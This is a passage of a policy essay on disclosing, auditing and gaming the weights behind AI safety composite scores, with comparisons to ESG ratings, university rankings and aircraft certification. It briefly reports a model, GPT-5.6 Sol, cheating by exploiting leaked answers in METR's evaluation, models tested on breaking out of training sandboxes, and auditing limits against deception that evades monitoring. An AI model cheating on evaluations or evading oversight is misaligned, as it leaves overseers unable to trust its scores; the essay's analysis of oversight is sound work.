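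Cotra, writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' claims, because the claims are often too vague to prove or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. She sees three benefits in publishing the evidence. AI companies could learn enough about each other's methods to copy them, which they find socially and legally difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Everyone could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

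She doesn't discuss composite weights. But if developers followed her advice, readers who disagreed with the developers' weighting could apply their own. This would be especially useful when a committee decides, because its members may be unable to say how much each result counted.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication can't provide enough assurance by itself, because many details are "legitimately confidential" and only experts can interpret them. They are also sceptical of companies that check their own work. They want independent auditors to have deep access to a company's private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, much as financial auditors do. (The paper has more than 40 authors, and they don't all endorse every claim in it.)

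The two positions have much in common. Cotra accepts some redactions to protect intellectual property, and says that METR withheld its prompts and code when it reported on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish detailed documentation when it is safe to do so. The two sides disagree mainly about how outsiders can know that an evaluator's judgement is good. Cotra wants outsiders to read the evidence, while Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and an official body to inspect the auditors.

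Cotra's approach seems the better default for composite weights, because readers can understand that one test counts for 50% and another for 10% without security clearance or a laboratory. Auditors are more useful for checking the component scores, which may require access to hazardous questions or a version of the model without safeguards.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how confident the auditor can be. The costs are their own rough estimates:

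| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
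| 2: Moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring system itself |
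| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection |

The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and level 3 perhaps in early 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

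At level 1, an auditor would mostly have to rely on the developer's own account of how it combined its results. At level 2, the auditor could rerun a sample of the tests, recalculate the composite, and check the decision records to see whether the developer had followed its release rule. But a developer might have tried ten sets of weights and recorded only the one that gave a pass. An auditor would probably need level 3 to catch this reliably, because that level includes access to internal communications about safety.

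The Illinois audits mainly check whether a developer complied with the law. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own measures and criteria for success, instead of only validating the company's chosen method.

### Redacting a report

A developer can publish a report with some parts blacked out and a reason for each redaction, as the American state laws already allow. This is a middle option between publishing everything and showing it only to an auditor, and the redactions determine what readers can still check.

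If the developer in the invented example publishes the component scores and the pass mark of 70 but redacts the weights, readers can confirm that Model B passes. They can't confirm that Model A does, because its weighted average could be anywhere from 40 to 95.

If the developer instead publishes equal weights and redacts the loss-of-control score, readers who know Model A passed can infer only that this score is at least 25. If the developer also publishes the composite of 75, readers can calculate that the redacted score is 40.

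Readers can't check whether a reason for redaction is honest without seeing the hidden text. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor could confirm that a company's public summary is fair, and that an arbitrator could settle disputes about what to redact.

### Confidentiality agreements and secure rooms

Experts can see more if they promise to keep it secret, like the drug companies in *Eisai* that received NICE's economic model. An expert with the scoring software and the component scores could try different weights, look for mistakes and report them to the developer or regulator. The public would have to trust the expert's conclusion, if the agreement allowed the expert to publish one. The owner also risks a leak, which a penalty for breaking the agreement can't undo. Brundage and colleagues note the related worry that an auditor working for several AI companies could carry information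 from one to another.

A regulator might limit this risk in a dispute by borrowing from EU trade secrets law, which lets courts restrict secret documents to a small group and give everyone else a redacted judgment. The group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Similarly, a regulator could let one expert for the developer and one for its critics examine a disputed formula.

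For more sensitive material, the developer can make reviewers work in a secure room or on a monitored computer. Companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms", where a separate team can study confidential information without passing it to the people making commercial decisions. With enough time and working software, a reviewer could trace a score from the raw test result to the composite. It is harder to prove that the software in the room is the version the developer used. Recalculating several published composites would be a good test, but the experience of the Houston teachers' expert suggests that this requires the underlying data as well as the code.

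Secure computing can also protect the evaluator's secrets from the developer. OpenMined's PySyft software is designed to let an outside body run private tests on a private model without either side revealing its secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Fixing the weights before the tests

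A developer could also file its weights, aggregation rule and threshold with a regulator before it tests the model, which scientists call pre-registration. After the tests, the regulator would apply the registered formula to the results and check whether it produces the verdict the developer announced. The regulator could then tell the public whether the developer had changed the formula, without publishing the weights.

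In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act would protect the regulator's copy of the weights. It requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential and to protect public and national security. Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, but the Article doesn't let a developer refuse a valid request just because the answer contains a trade secret.

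The public could check more if the developer also published a cryptographic hash of the formula, a kind of digital fingerprint. If the developer later released the formula, anyone could confirm that it matched the hash. The developer would have to add a long random number to the formula before hashing it, because otherwise the weights would be easy to guess. A computer could almost instantly try all 5,151 ways to divide 100% among three tests in whole percentages.

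Pre-registration can show that a developer didn't change the weights after filing them, but not that the weights were sensible. A developer could run the tests privately, choose weights that gave a pass, and then file the formula, so the regulator would need some way to know when testing began. The filing would also have to cover how to score disputed results, such as whether cheating counts as failure. Otherwise, the developer could keep the weights fixed and change the component scores. A committee that uses no formula has no weights to register, but it could say in advance which results would make it refuse to release the model.

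## Does publishing the weights improve a rating or help people game it?

AI developers rarely publish weights for a safety score, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when they do. Ratings of companies, countries and universities have a longer record. Raters of companies have disagreed much more about the underlying scores than about the weights, and two well-known ranking scandals involved bad data fed into a public formula.

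### Why company ratings disagree

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how a company treats the environment, its workers and its shareholders. These ratings are usually composite scores, and several firms sell competing ratings of the same companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

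The researchers obtained the 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. They averaged each rater's indicators within each category, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced the rater's overall scores. This let them split the difference between two ratings into three parts:

- **Scope:** one rater covers a category that the other leaves out.
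- **Measurement:** both raters cover a category but score the company differently on it.
- **Weight:** both raters cover a category but count it differently.

Suppose two evaluators test the same AI model on biology and cybersecurity. The first scores it 90 and 60 and gives biology two-thirds of the weight, for a composite of 80. The second scores it 60 on both tests, so its composite is 60. If both evaluators gave biology seven-twelfths of the weight, the composites would be 77.5 and 60. Measurement therefore explains 17.5 points of the 20-point gap, and weights explain the other 2.5. Berg and colleagues did a similar calculation for every pair of raters, using common weights they estimated from the data.

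| Source of disagreement | Average share | Range across pairs of raters | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | 17% to 79% | Finding out how each rater produces its data |
| Scope | 38% | 12% to 81% | Comparing only the categories both raters cover |
| Weight | 6% | −10% to 22% | Using the same weights |

A share can be negative because differences in weights sometimes cancel out differences in scope. The split also depends on how the researchers sorted the indicators and calculated the shares. Measurement's share rose to 60% with another set of categories, and scope mattered as much as measurement with another method, but weights played a minor role in both cases.

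Some of the measurement disagreements were about plain facts. It should be easy to establish whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, but the raters' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

The small share for weights is surprising, because the raters had very different priorities. The three most important categories for the rater KLD were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay. None of these was in the top three for Moody's ESG. One likely reason is that a rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. If all the component scores are similar, changing the weights makes little difference. For S&P Global, a tenth of the categories explained 75% of the variation in its ratings.

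The 6% figure from ESG ratings therefore may not hold for AI. In the invented example, one of Model A's scores is far below the others, so its verdict depends heavily on the weights. The 6% figure is also an average over hundreds of companies, so weights could still determine the result in a close case.

### What to disclose first

If AI evaluators disagree for similar reasons, a developer should first disclose its component scores and how it measured them. Next, it should list the tests it ran, including any it left out of the composite, and then disclose the weights.

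Another reason for this order is that outsiders can sometimes work out the weights from the component scores, but not the reverse. Using category scores, Berg and colleagues explained 79% to 99% of the variation in overall scores, depending on the rater. The fit was worst for MSCI, which used different weights for different industries.

However, they had data on 924 companies. A developer that releases a few models a year gives outsiders far less data, so it can't assume that they will work out the weights. Even though the weights came third, that is a poor reason to leave them out, because they take up only a few lines. A list of weights also has to name the tests they apply to, so it shows most of the scope as well.

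### The EU's rules for ESG ratings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since July 2, 2026, requires ESG raters to give separate environmental, social and governance ratings by default. They may combine the three into one rating only if they publish the weight of each and explain their weighting method. An AI law could similarly let developers choose between reporting their results separately and publishing a composite with its weights.

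The public also gets an overview of the rater's methods, data sources and topics. Rated companies and users of the ratings get more, including the main indicators, the weighting method and the result for each of the three categories. Raters must also keep records for at least five years in enough detail for someone to replicate a rating.

This nearly reverses the order that the research on disagreement suggests. The public learns the top-level weights, while customers and rated companies get the scores those weights apply to. The public weights are also very broad, so a rater could count biodiversity ten times as much as water within the environmental category, and the public might not find out. Raters don't have to reveal trade secrets, so they may also resist giving their customers the finer weights.

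The Regulation requires a rater to notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. The company can't use this procedure to influence the method or the result. Public authorities can't interfere with the content of ratings or methods either, so a rater may publish badly chosen weights and keep using them.

It is too early to tell whether the rules have improved the ratings. No rater had been through authorisation when the rules took effect, according to Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation*. The register kept by the raters' supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), was updated in August and includes small firms such as Ecomate and Creditreform Rating (*List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, 2026). Other existing raters had until November 2 to apply,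 according to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026). Since then, third parties may distribute ratings only from raters that have applied or are on the register, according to Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026* (2026). The European Commission has until January 2029 to evaluate the Regulation, including whether it has made ratings better and more reliable.

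Britain has chosen a similar model. Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026) explains that ESG raters will have to publish a minimum set of information and give more to their direct users, with protection for trade secrets. The rules take effect in June 2028. The financial regulator, the FCA, says they do not prescribe a methodology.

There is a good argument for letting raters choose their own methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because doing so would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They object to all raters using the same formula, whether or not it is public. *Aggregate Confusion*, which shares three authors with that paper, calls on raters to communicate their aggregation rules clearly.

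### Altered data at the World Bank

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Its public formula gave ten topics equal weight. The Bank ended the index in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the data.

WilmerHale reported that China was due to fall from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. Staff first considered changing the method, such as by including data from Hong Kong. They then changed some of China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, which returned China to 78th place. WilmerHale attributed the changes to pressure from the Bank's leadership. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the firm's account of her role.

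A reader who redid the published calculation would also have put China 78th. The irregularities came to light because people reported them inside the Bank in 2020. But the public formula may have helped, since readers would probably have noticed if China's score had suddenly included Hong Kong. Similarly, a developer that publishes its weights can't quietly change them to help a model pass.

### Columbia University's class sizes

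The magazine US News & World Report publishes the weights in its ranking of American universities. Columbia University tied for second in the ranking that came out in September 2021. The following February, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, challenged several figures the university had supplied.

Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the university's online class directory to estimate that the true figure was between 63% and 67%. Columbia reviewed its data and acknowledged in September 2022 that it had used outdated or incorrect methods. It lowered the class-size figure to 57% and its reported share of full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field from 100% to about 95%.

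US News then ranked Columbia 18th. Columbia had declined to submit data for the new edition and US News had to use other sources, so the fall can't be attributed to the errors alone.

Class size counted for 8% of the ranking, so anyone could see that the figure mattered, but Thaddeus needed the class directory to discover that it was wrong. Outsiders often have no comparable source for AI models. Reuel and colleagues found that usually only one party has reported a model's result on a given benchmark. If that party has made a mistake, publishing the weights won't reveal it.

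### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the leaderboard's rules favoured a few large developers, which could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

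A developer can gain from this even if none of its versions is better than the others. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally safe versions of a model, each of which would score 66 on average, with a standard error of 3 points. The highest-scoring version would be expected to score about 72 purely by luck, enough to pass a threshold of 70. On a fresh test, that version's expected score would be 66 again. A reader who knew all the weights but not the number of versions tested would have no reason to doubt the score of 72.

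Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the prompts and votes, and in one of the researchers' experiments, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one company's choice to submit more was not unfair to the others. It also said that it published scores only for publicly released models, so developers couldn't simply report their highest private score. It objected that the 112% gain came from a separate benchmark with an AI judge, and so didn't measure how much a model would gain in human votes.

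The last objection is fair. The point about public release is weaker, because in April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta released for download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it updated its own policies.

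Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe, so this episode doesn't show that developers have gamed a safety score. But the same method would work just as well on a safety score. A developer could guard against this by disclosing how many versions it tested and retesting the one it chose.

### Publishing weights is not publishing questions

The risk of gaming is a much better reason to hide test questions than weights. A developer that has the questions can train its model on the right answers, which raises the score even if the model is no safer when someone words the request differently. A capable model may also exploit leaked answers without its developer's help, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

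A developer that knows loss of control counts for half the score still has to raise its result on questions it hasn't seen. An evaluator can therefore publish its weights and describe the kinds of questions it asks while keeping the questions private. It would also need to replace the questions from time to time, because a developer that takes the same test repeatedly may learn something about them from its scores.

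Keeping the weights secret can make gaming harder only when someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, sets them.

### When known weights misdirect effort

If a regulator publishes its weights, a developer can calculate the cheapest way to pass. Suppose raising the score on test i by one point costs cᵢ, and the test has weight wᵢ. The developer can raise a weighted average most cheaply by working on the test with the highest wᵢ ÷ cᵢ.

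Suppose Model C scores 60 in biology, 75 in cyber and 60 in loss of control. With equal weights its average is 65, so it needs 15 more points in total to reach the threshold of 70. If a point takes one week of work in biology, three weeks in loss of control and more than three in cyber, the developer can pass in 15 weeks by raising biology to 75 and leaving loss of control at 60.

Giving loss of control half the weight doesn't fix this. It now has twice the weight of biology, but raising it by a point still takes three times as long. The developer would raise biology to 85 in 25 weeks, because passing by improving loss of control would take 37.5 weeks. The regulator would have to give loss of control more than three times the weight of biology to change the developer's priorities, and it probably wouldn't know how long each point takes the developer.

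The developer in this example has made its model safer in biology, so this is a milder problem than training on the answers. But the model has passed without any progress on loss of control, which may be the more serious risk. Anything with no weight gets even less attention. Berg and colleagues similarly warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one ESG rating may improve that rating and neglect other important issues.

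A sharp cutoff inside a component score can also distort behaviour. US News rewarded universities for classes with fewer than 20 students, although a class of 19 is hardly different from a class of 20. *Boston* magazine reported in 2014 that Northeastern University had capped more of its classes at 19.

Secret weights would discourage some of this. If Model C's developer didn't know the weights, it could be sure of passing only by scoring at least 70 on every test. That would take 40 weeks, 30 of them on loss of control. But a regulator could get the same result by publicly requiring at least 70 on every test, because a developer couldn't then make up for a low score on one test by raising its score on another that takes less work to improve.

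Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. Each verdict gives a developer some information about the weights, so a large company that submits many models would gradually learn how to pass, while a newcomer would still have to guess.

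## How independent are evaluators employed by the developer?

Internal evaluators usually know a model's component scores better than anyone, but they work for the company that wants to release it. The company sets their pay, and its executives can overrule them. California and EU law protect evaluators who report certain dangers or breaches to the authorities, but neither gives them a general right to publish a score or an objection. Outside evaluators can speak more freely, but many depend on the company for access to its models, and at least one has other business with it.

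### Tests, judgements and drafts

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, typically assess risk. Internal teams first assess what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outside assessments can support both stages "where appropriate".

Internal evaluators choose and run the tests, interpret unclear results, advise the people who decide on release, and usually help draft the system card. At each step they can change how much a result counts, for example by leaving out a test or calling it unreliable.

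Outsiders would have trouble replacing evaluators employed by the developer. Internal evaluators can test a model while it is still in training and ask the engineers who built it why a score has changed. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed systems it uses for training, a test that would be hard to arrange for outsiders. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

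The drawback is the conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a speech that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. An internal evaluator who finds a serious problem may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months. Her manager decides whether to promote her, and if she owns shares in the company, a successful launch may raise their value.

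These pressures can bias a result even if nobody lies. Suppose an evaluator rechecks every test that makes the model look dangerous but accepts the reassuring results as they are. She will catch the mistakes that lower the model's score and miss the ones that raise it, so the composite will come out too high even though each correction is honest.

Evaluators employed by the developer also have reasons to report risks accurately. Many take the job because they worry about AI, and a disaster would hurt the company's shares. Outsiders rarely repeat a developer's tests, so it is hard to tell how much bias there is in practice.

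Evaluators' independence also depends on whom they report to. *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that OpenAI reorganized its safety department in July 2026 after its head, Johannes Heidecke, resigned. The department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. That could make their advice more effective, but they now report to someone who is also responsible for research that their findings may delay.

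### Who can overrule them

Internal evaluators at OpenAI report their results to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to oppose leadership too often.

The chair makes the group's final decisions when they are needed, so a majority of members may not be able to issue a warning. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse leadership's decision, but board members who rely on leadership for information may not learn that an evaluator disagreed.

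Under the same framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. In a November 2026 blog post, however, OpenAI wrote only that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may just be loose, or the group may no longer see every case. The group's powers may also change in the rewrite of the framework that the Free Press Journal reported.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. It also says it can't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

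A veto would strengthen OpenAI's group, but leadership would still choose its members, so they would also need secure terms. Executives can reply that they are responsible for the company and that a small group of experts may be wrong. One compromise would let executives stop a release the group had approved, but not approve one it had opposed.

Even if evaluators have no veto, a written record makes it easier to find out when leadership has overridden them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification. If the document included those recommendations, a regulator could see whether leadership had followed them.

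### Can an evaluator make her disagreement public?

Suppose an internal evaluator in the invented example thinks loss of control should count for half of Model A's composite. The model scores 66.25 and fails with her weights, but it scores 75 and passes with the equal weights her managers prefer.

An evaluator employed by the developer can object inside the company. OpenAI, for example, lets any employee raise concerns about how it applies its framework. The framework's list of what OpenAI will publish covers test results and the reasons for a release but does not mention dissent, so an evaluator's objection could remain internal.

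An evaluator's confidentiality contract probably forbids her from telling anyone outside the company about a problem. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages staff from approaching the federal government. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy, but says the company undermines that policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

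A contract doesn't block every disclosure. Since 2016, US law has protected people from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This could cover secret weights, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing the person who reported them. Two laws and a bill deal with retaliation:

| | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
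|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | In committee as of June 2026 |
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
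| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem | The employer's reporting channel, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in some circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with the power to act |

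SB 53 would protect the evaluator only if assessing these risks was part of her job. A colleague who tested political balance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell their officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly. The evaluator's concern could therefore reach the board without her manager's approval.

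A disagreement about weights is not in itself a danger or a violation. If the developer published the score of 75 but concealed the 40 for loss of control, she could reasonably believe that it had misled the public, and SB 53 would protect her if she gave both scores to the attorney general. If the developer published everything, she would have to argue that releasing Model A was itself a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder to support with a disagreement about weights.

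EU law gives her a similar choice of arguments. If the developer had to report its reasons for accepting a risk and left out the real ones, she could tell the AI Office. The directive would protect her even if her contract required silence, provided she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

She could also go to the press if she had reported the breach to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The developer may have released another model by then. She could go public sooner if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach put the public in imminent danger, or that the authorities were unlikely to deal with it. It is less clear how far the directive would help an evaluator working in San Francisco.

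The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that a whistleblower would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

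An employee who won a case under the bill could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights, even one that required private arbitration. But the bill covers only disclosures to officials, Congress and people within the company, so she still couldn't safely publish the scores.

Six senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us), although 22 groups had endorsed it, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Congress has also considered protecting whistleblowers in a broader AI law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists these protections in the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

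### Outsiders who need the developer

An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access to its models, money or goodwill, though not for a promotion. Three recent cases in NPR's report show different kinds of dependence.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, and give them access similar to an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first partnership of its kind. Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic persuade businesses to adopt its AI tools. If Accenture's evaluators reported that a model was unsafe, they could hurt a product that their firm helps promote. The companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict, and Accenture referred NPR to those releases when asked for comment.

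METR has a less direct financial tie. It says it takes no payment from AI companies, except for some free computing power when it uses their products. It has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

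These ties don't prevent METR from publishing unflattering results, such as its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But readers can't see the criticisms an evaluator decides not to make, so the disclosure is still useful.

The U.S. Senate bill protects employees and contractors from an employer that pays them for their work. Because METR refuses payment from AI companies, the bill might not protect its staff if a company cut off their access after an unwelcome report.

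OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. Testing for four days might reveal a serious problem, but finding none would be weak evidence that none existed. A reader who didn't know about the short deadline would probably give a reassuring result from SecureBio too much weight.

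Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Finding evaluators with no ties would be difficult. There are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the necessary expertise have probably worked together before. A rule against any ties might exclude most of the people who could spot a mistake.

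### The Forum's standard and its letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It includes questions about the conditions of the work and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that time with Astra.

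In September 2026, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on what they find.
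2. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise. It should let them share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its own employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for redacting sensitive details.
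4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even if the findings are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Accenture's role at Anthropic seems to come closest to the fifth condition. It probably fails the first, unless its other business with the company is too small to be significant. The free computing power METR receives is harder to classify, because a company could stop providing it after an unfavourable finding, even though it isn't a payment for a favourable one.

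The second condition is the most relevant to composite scores. If an embedded evaluator thought Model A should fail and the developer's staff thought it should pass, the public could learn that they disagreed and why. But the condition doesn't mention disagreements among the staff. If an internal evaluator privately described one to an embedded evaluator, the letter would protect only the embedded evaluator from retaliation. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, either.

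The letter's signatories include well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several evaluation organizations, which could gain work if companies followed the advice. All signed in a personal capacity. They accept that embedded evaluators can't meet every need for oversight, and that companies should also give the public and independent researchers more information.

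Miranda Bogen, another signatory, thinks testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to support them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a separate paper, she and her co-authors also warn that companies could capture the people who assess them.

The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the FRONTIER Act would add rules on who qualifies. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx says that the July version requires the largest developers to retain assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill addresses assessors' conflicts of interest and has the Government Accountability Office review their independence every year. amuseonx worries that a shortage of licensed assessors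 would hold back new companies. A shortage could also make assessors less independent, since a company that discovers its usual assessor has a conflict may have nobody else to hire.

### Company employees who certify aircraft

Manufacturers' employees have long served as safety inspectors in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorize a company's staff to make some certification decisions on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, the company pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they approve part of a design.

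Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA about that result.

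The committee also described cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about problems and did not pass them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered reported potential undue pressure. The simulator result was equivalent to a very low component score, and it didn't reach the people relying on the overall safety verdict.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and provide them with an adviser. A manufacturer can't forbid these employees to talk to the FAA, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour that underlie a critical system before it lets a manufacturer's staff certify that system.

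These reforms did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions. Internal AI evaluators are vulnerable in the same way, and they lack the official status that Boeing's staff had even before the crashes.

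The comparison is limited because aircraft certifiers apply a regulator's standards, while AI evaluators mostly apply thresholds their employer chose. A new airliner also can't carry passengers without the FAA's approval, but an AI developer generally doesn't need permission to release a model, so its evaluators don't act on behalf of any authority. Finally, crash investigators can check a certifier's judgement against what later happened to the plane, but nobody can yet do this for judgements about catastrophic AI risks.

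A direct line to a regulator could still work for AI if the regulator had enough experts to answer the calls. Under the U.S. Senate bill, complaints to the Labor Department would follow the procedure in the law that protects aviation workers who report safety problems.

### What a report should say about the people behind a score

A report on a composite score should state who set the weights (a job title is usually enough) and whether they did so before the tests. If a committee weighed the results without a formula, the report should state who sat on it, who appointed them, and which results they relied on most.

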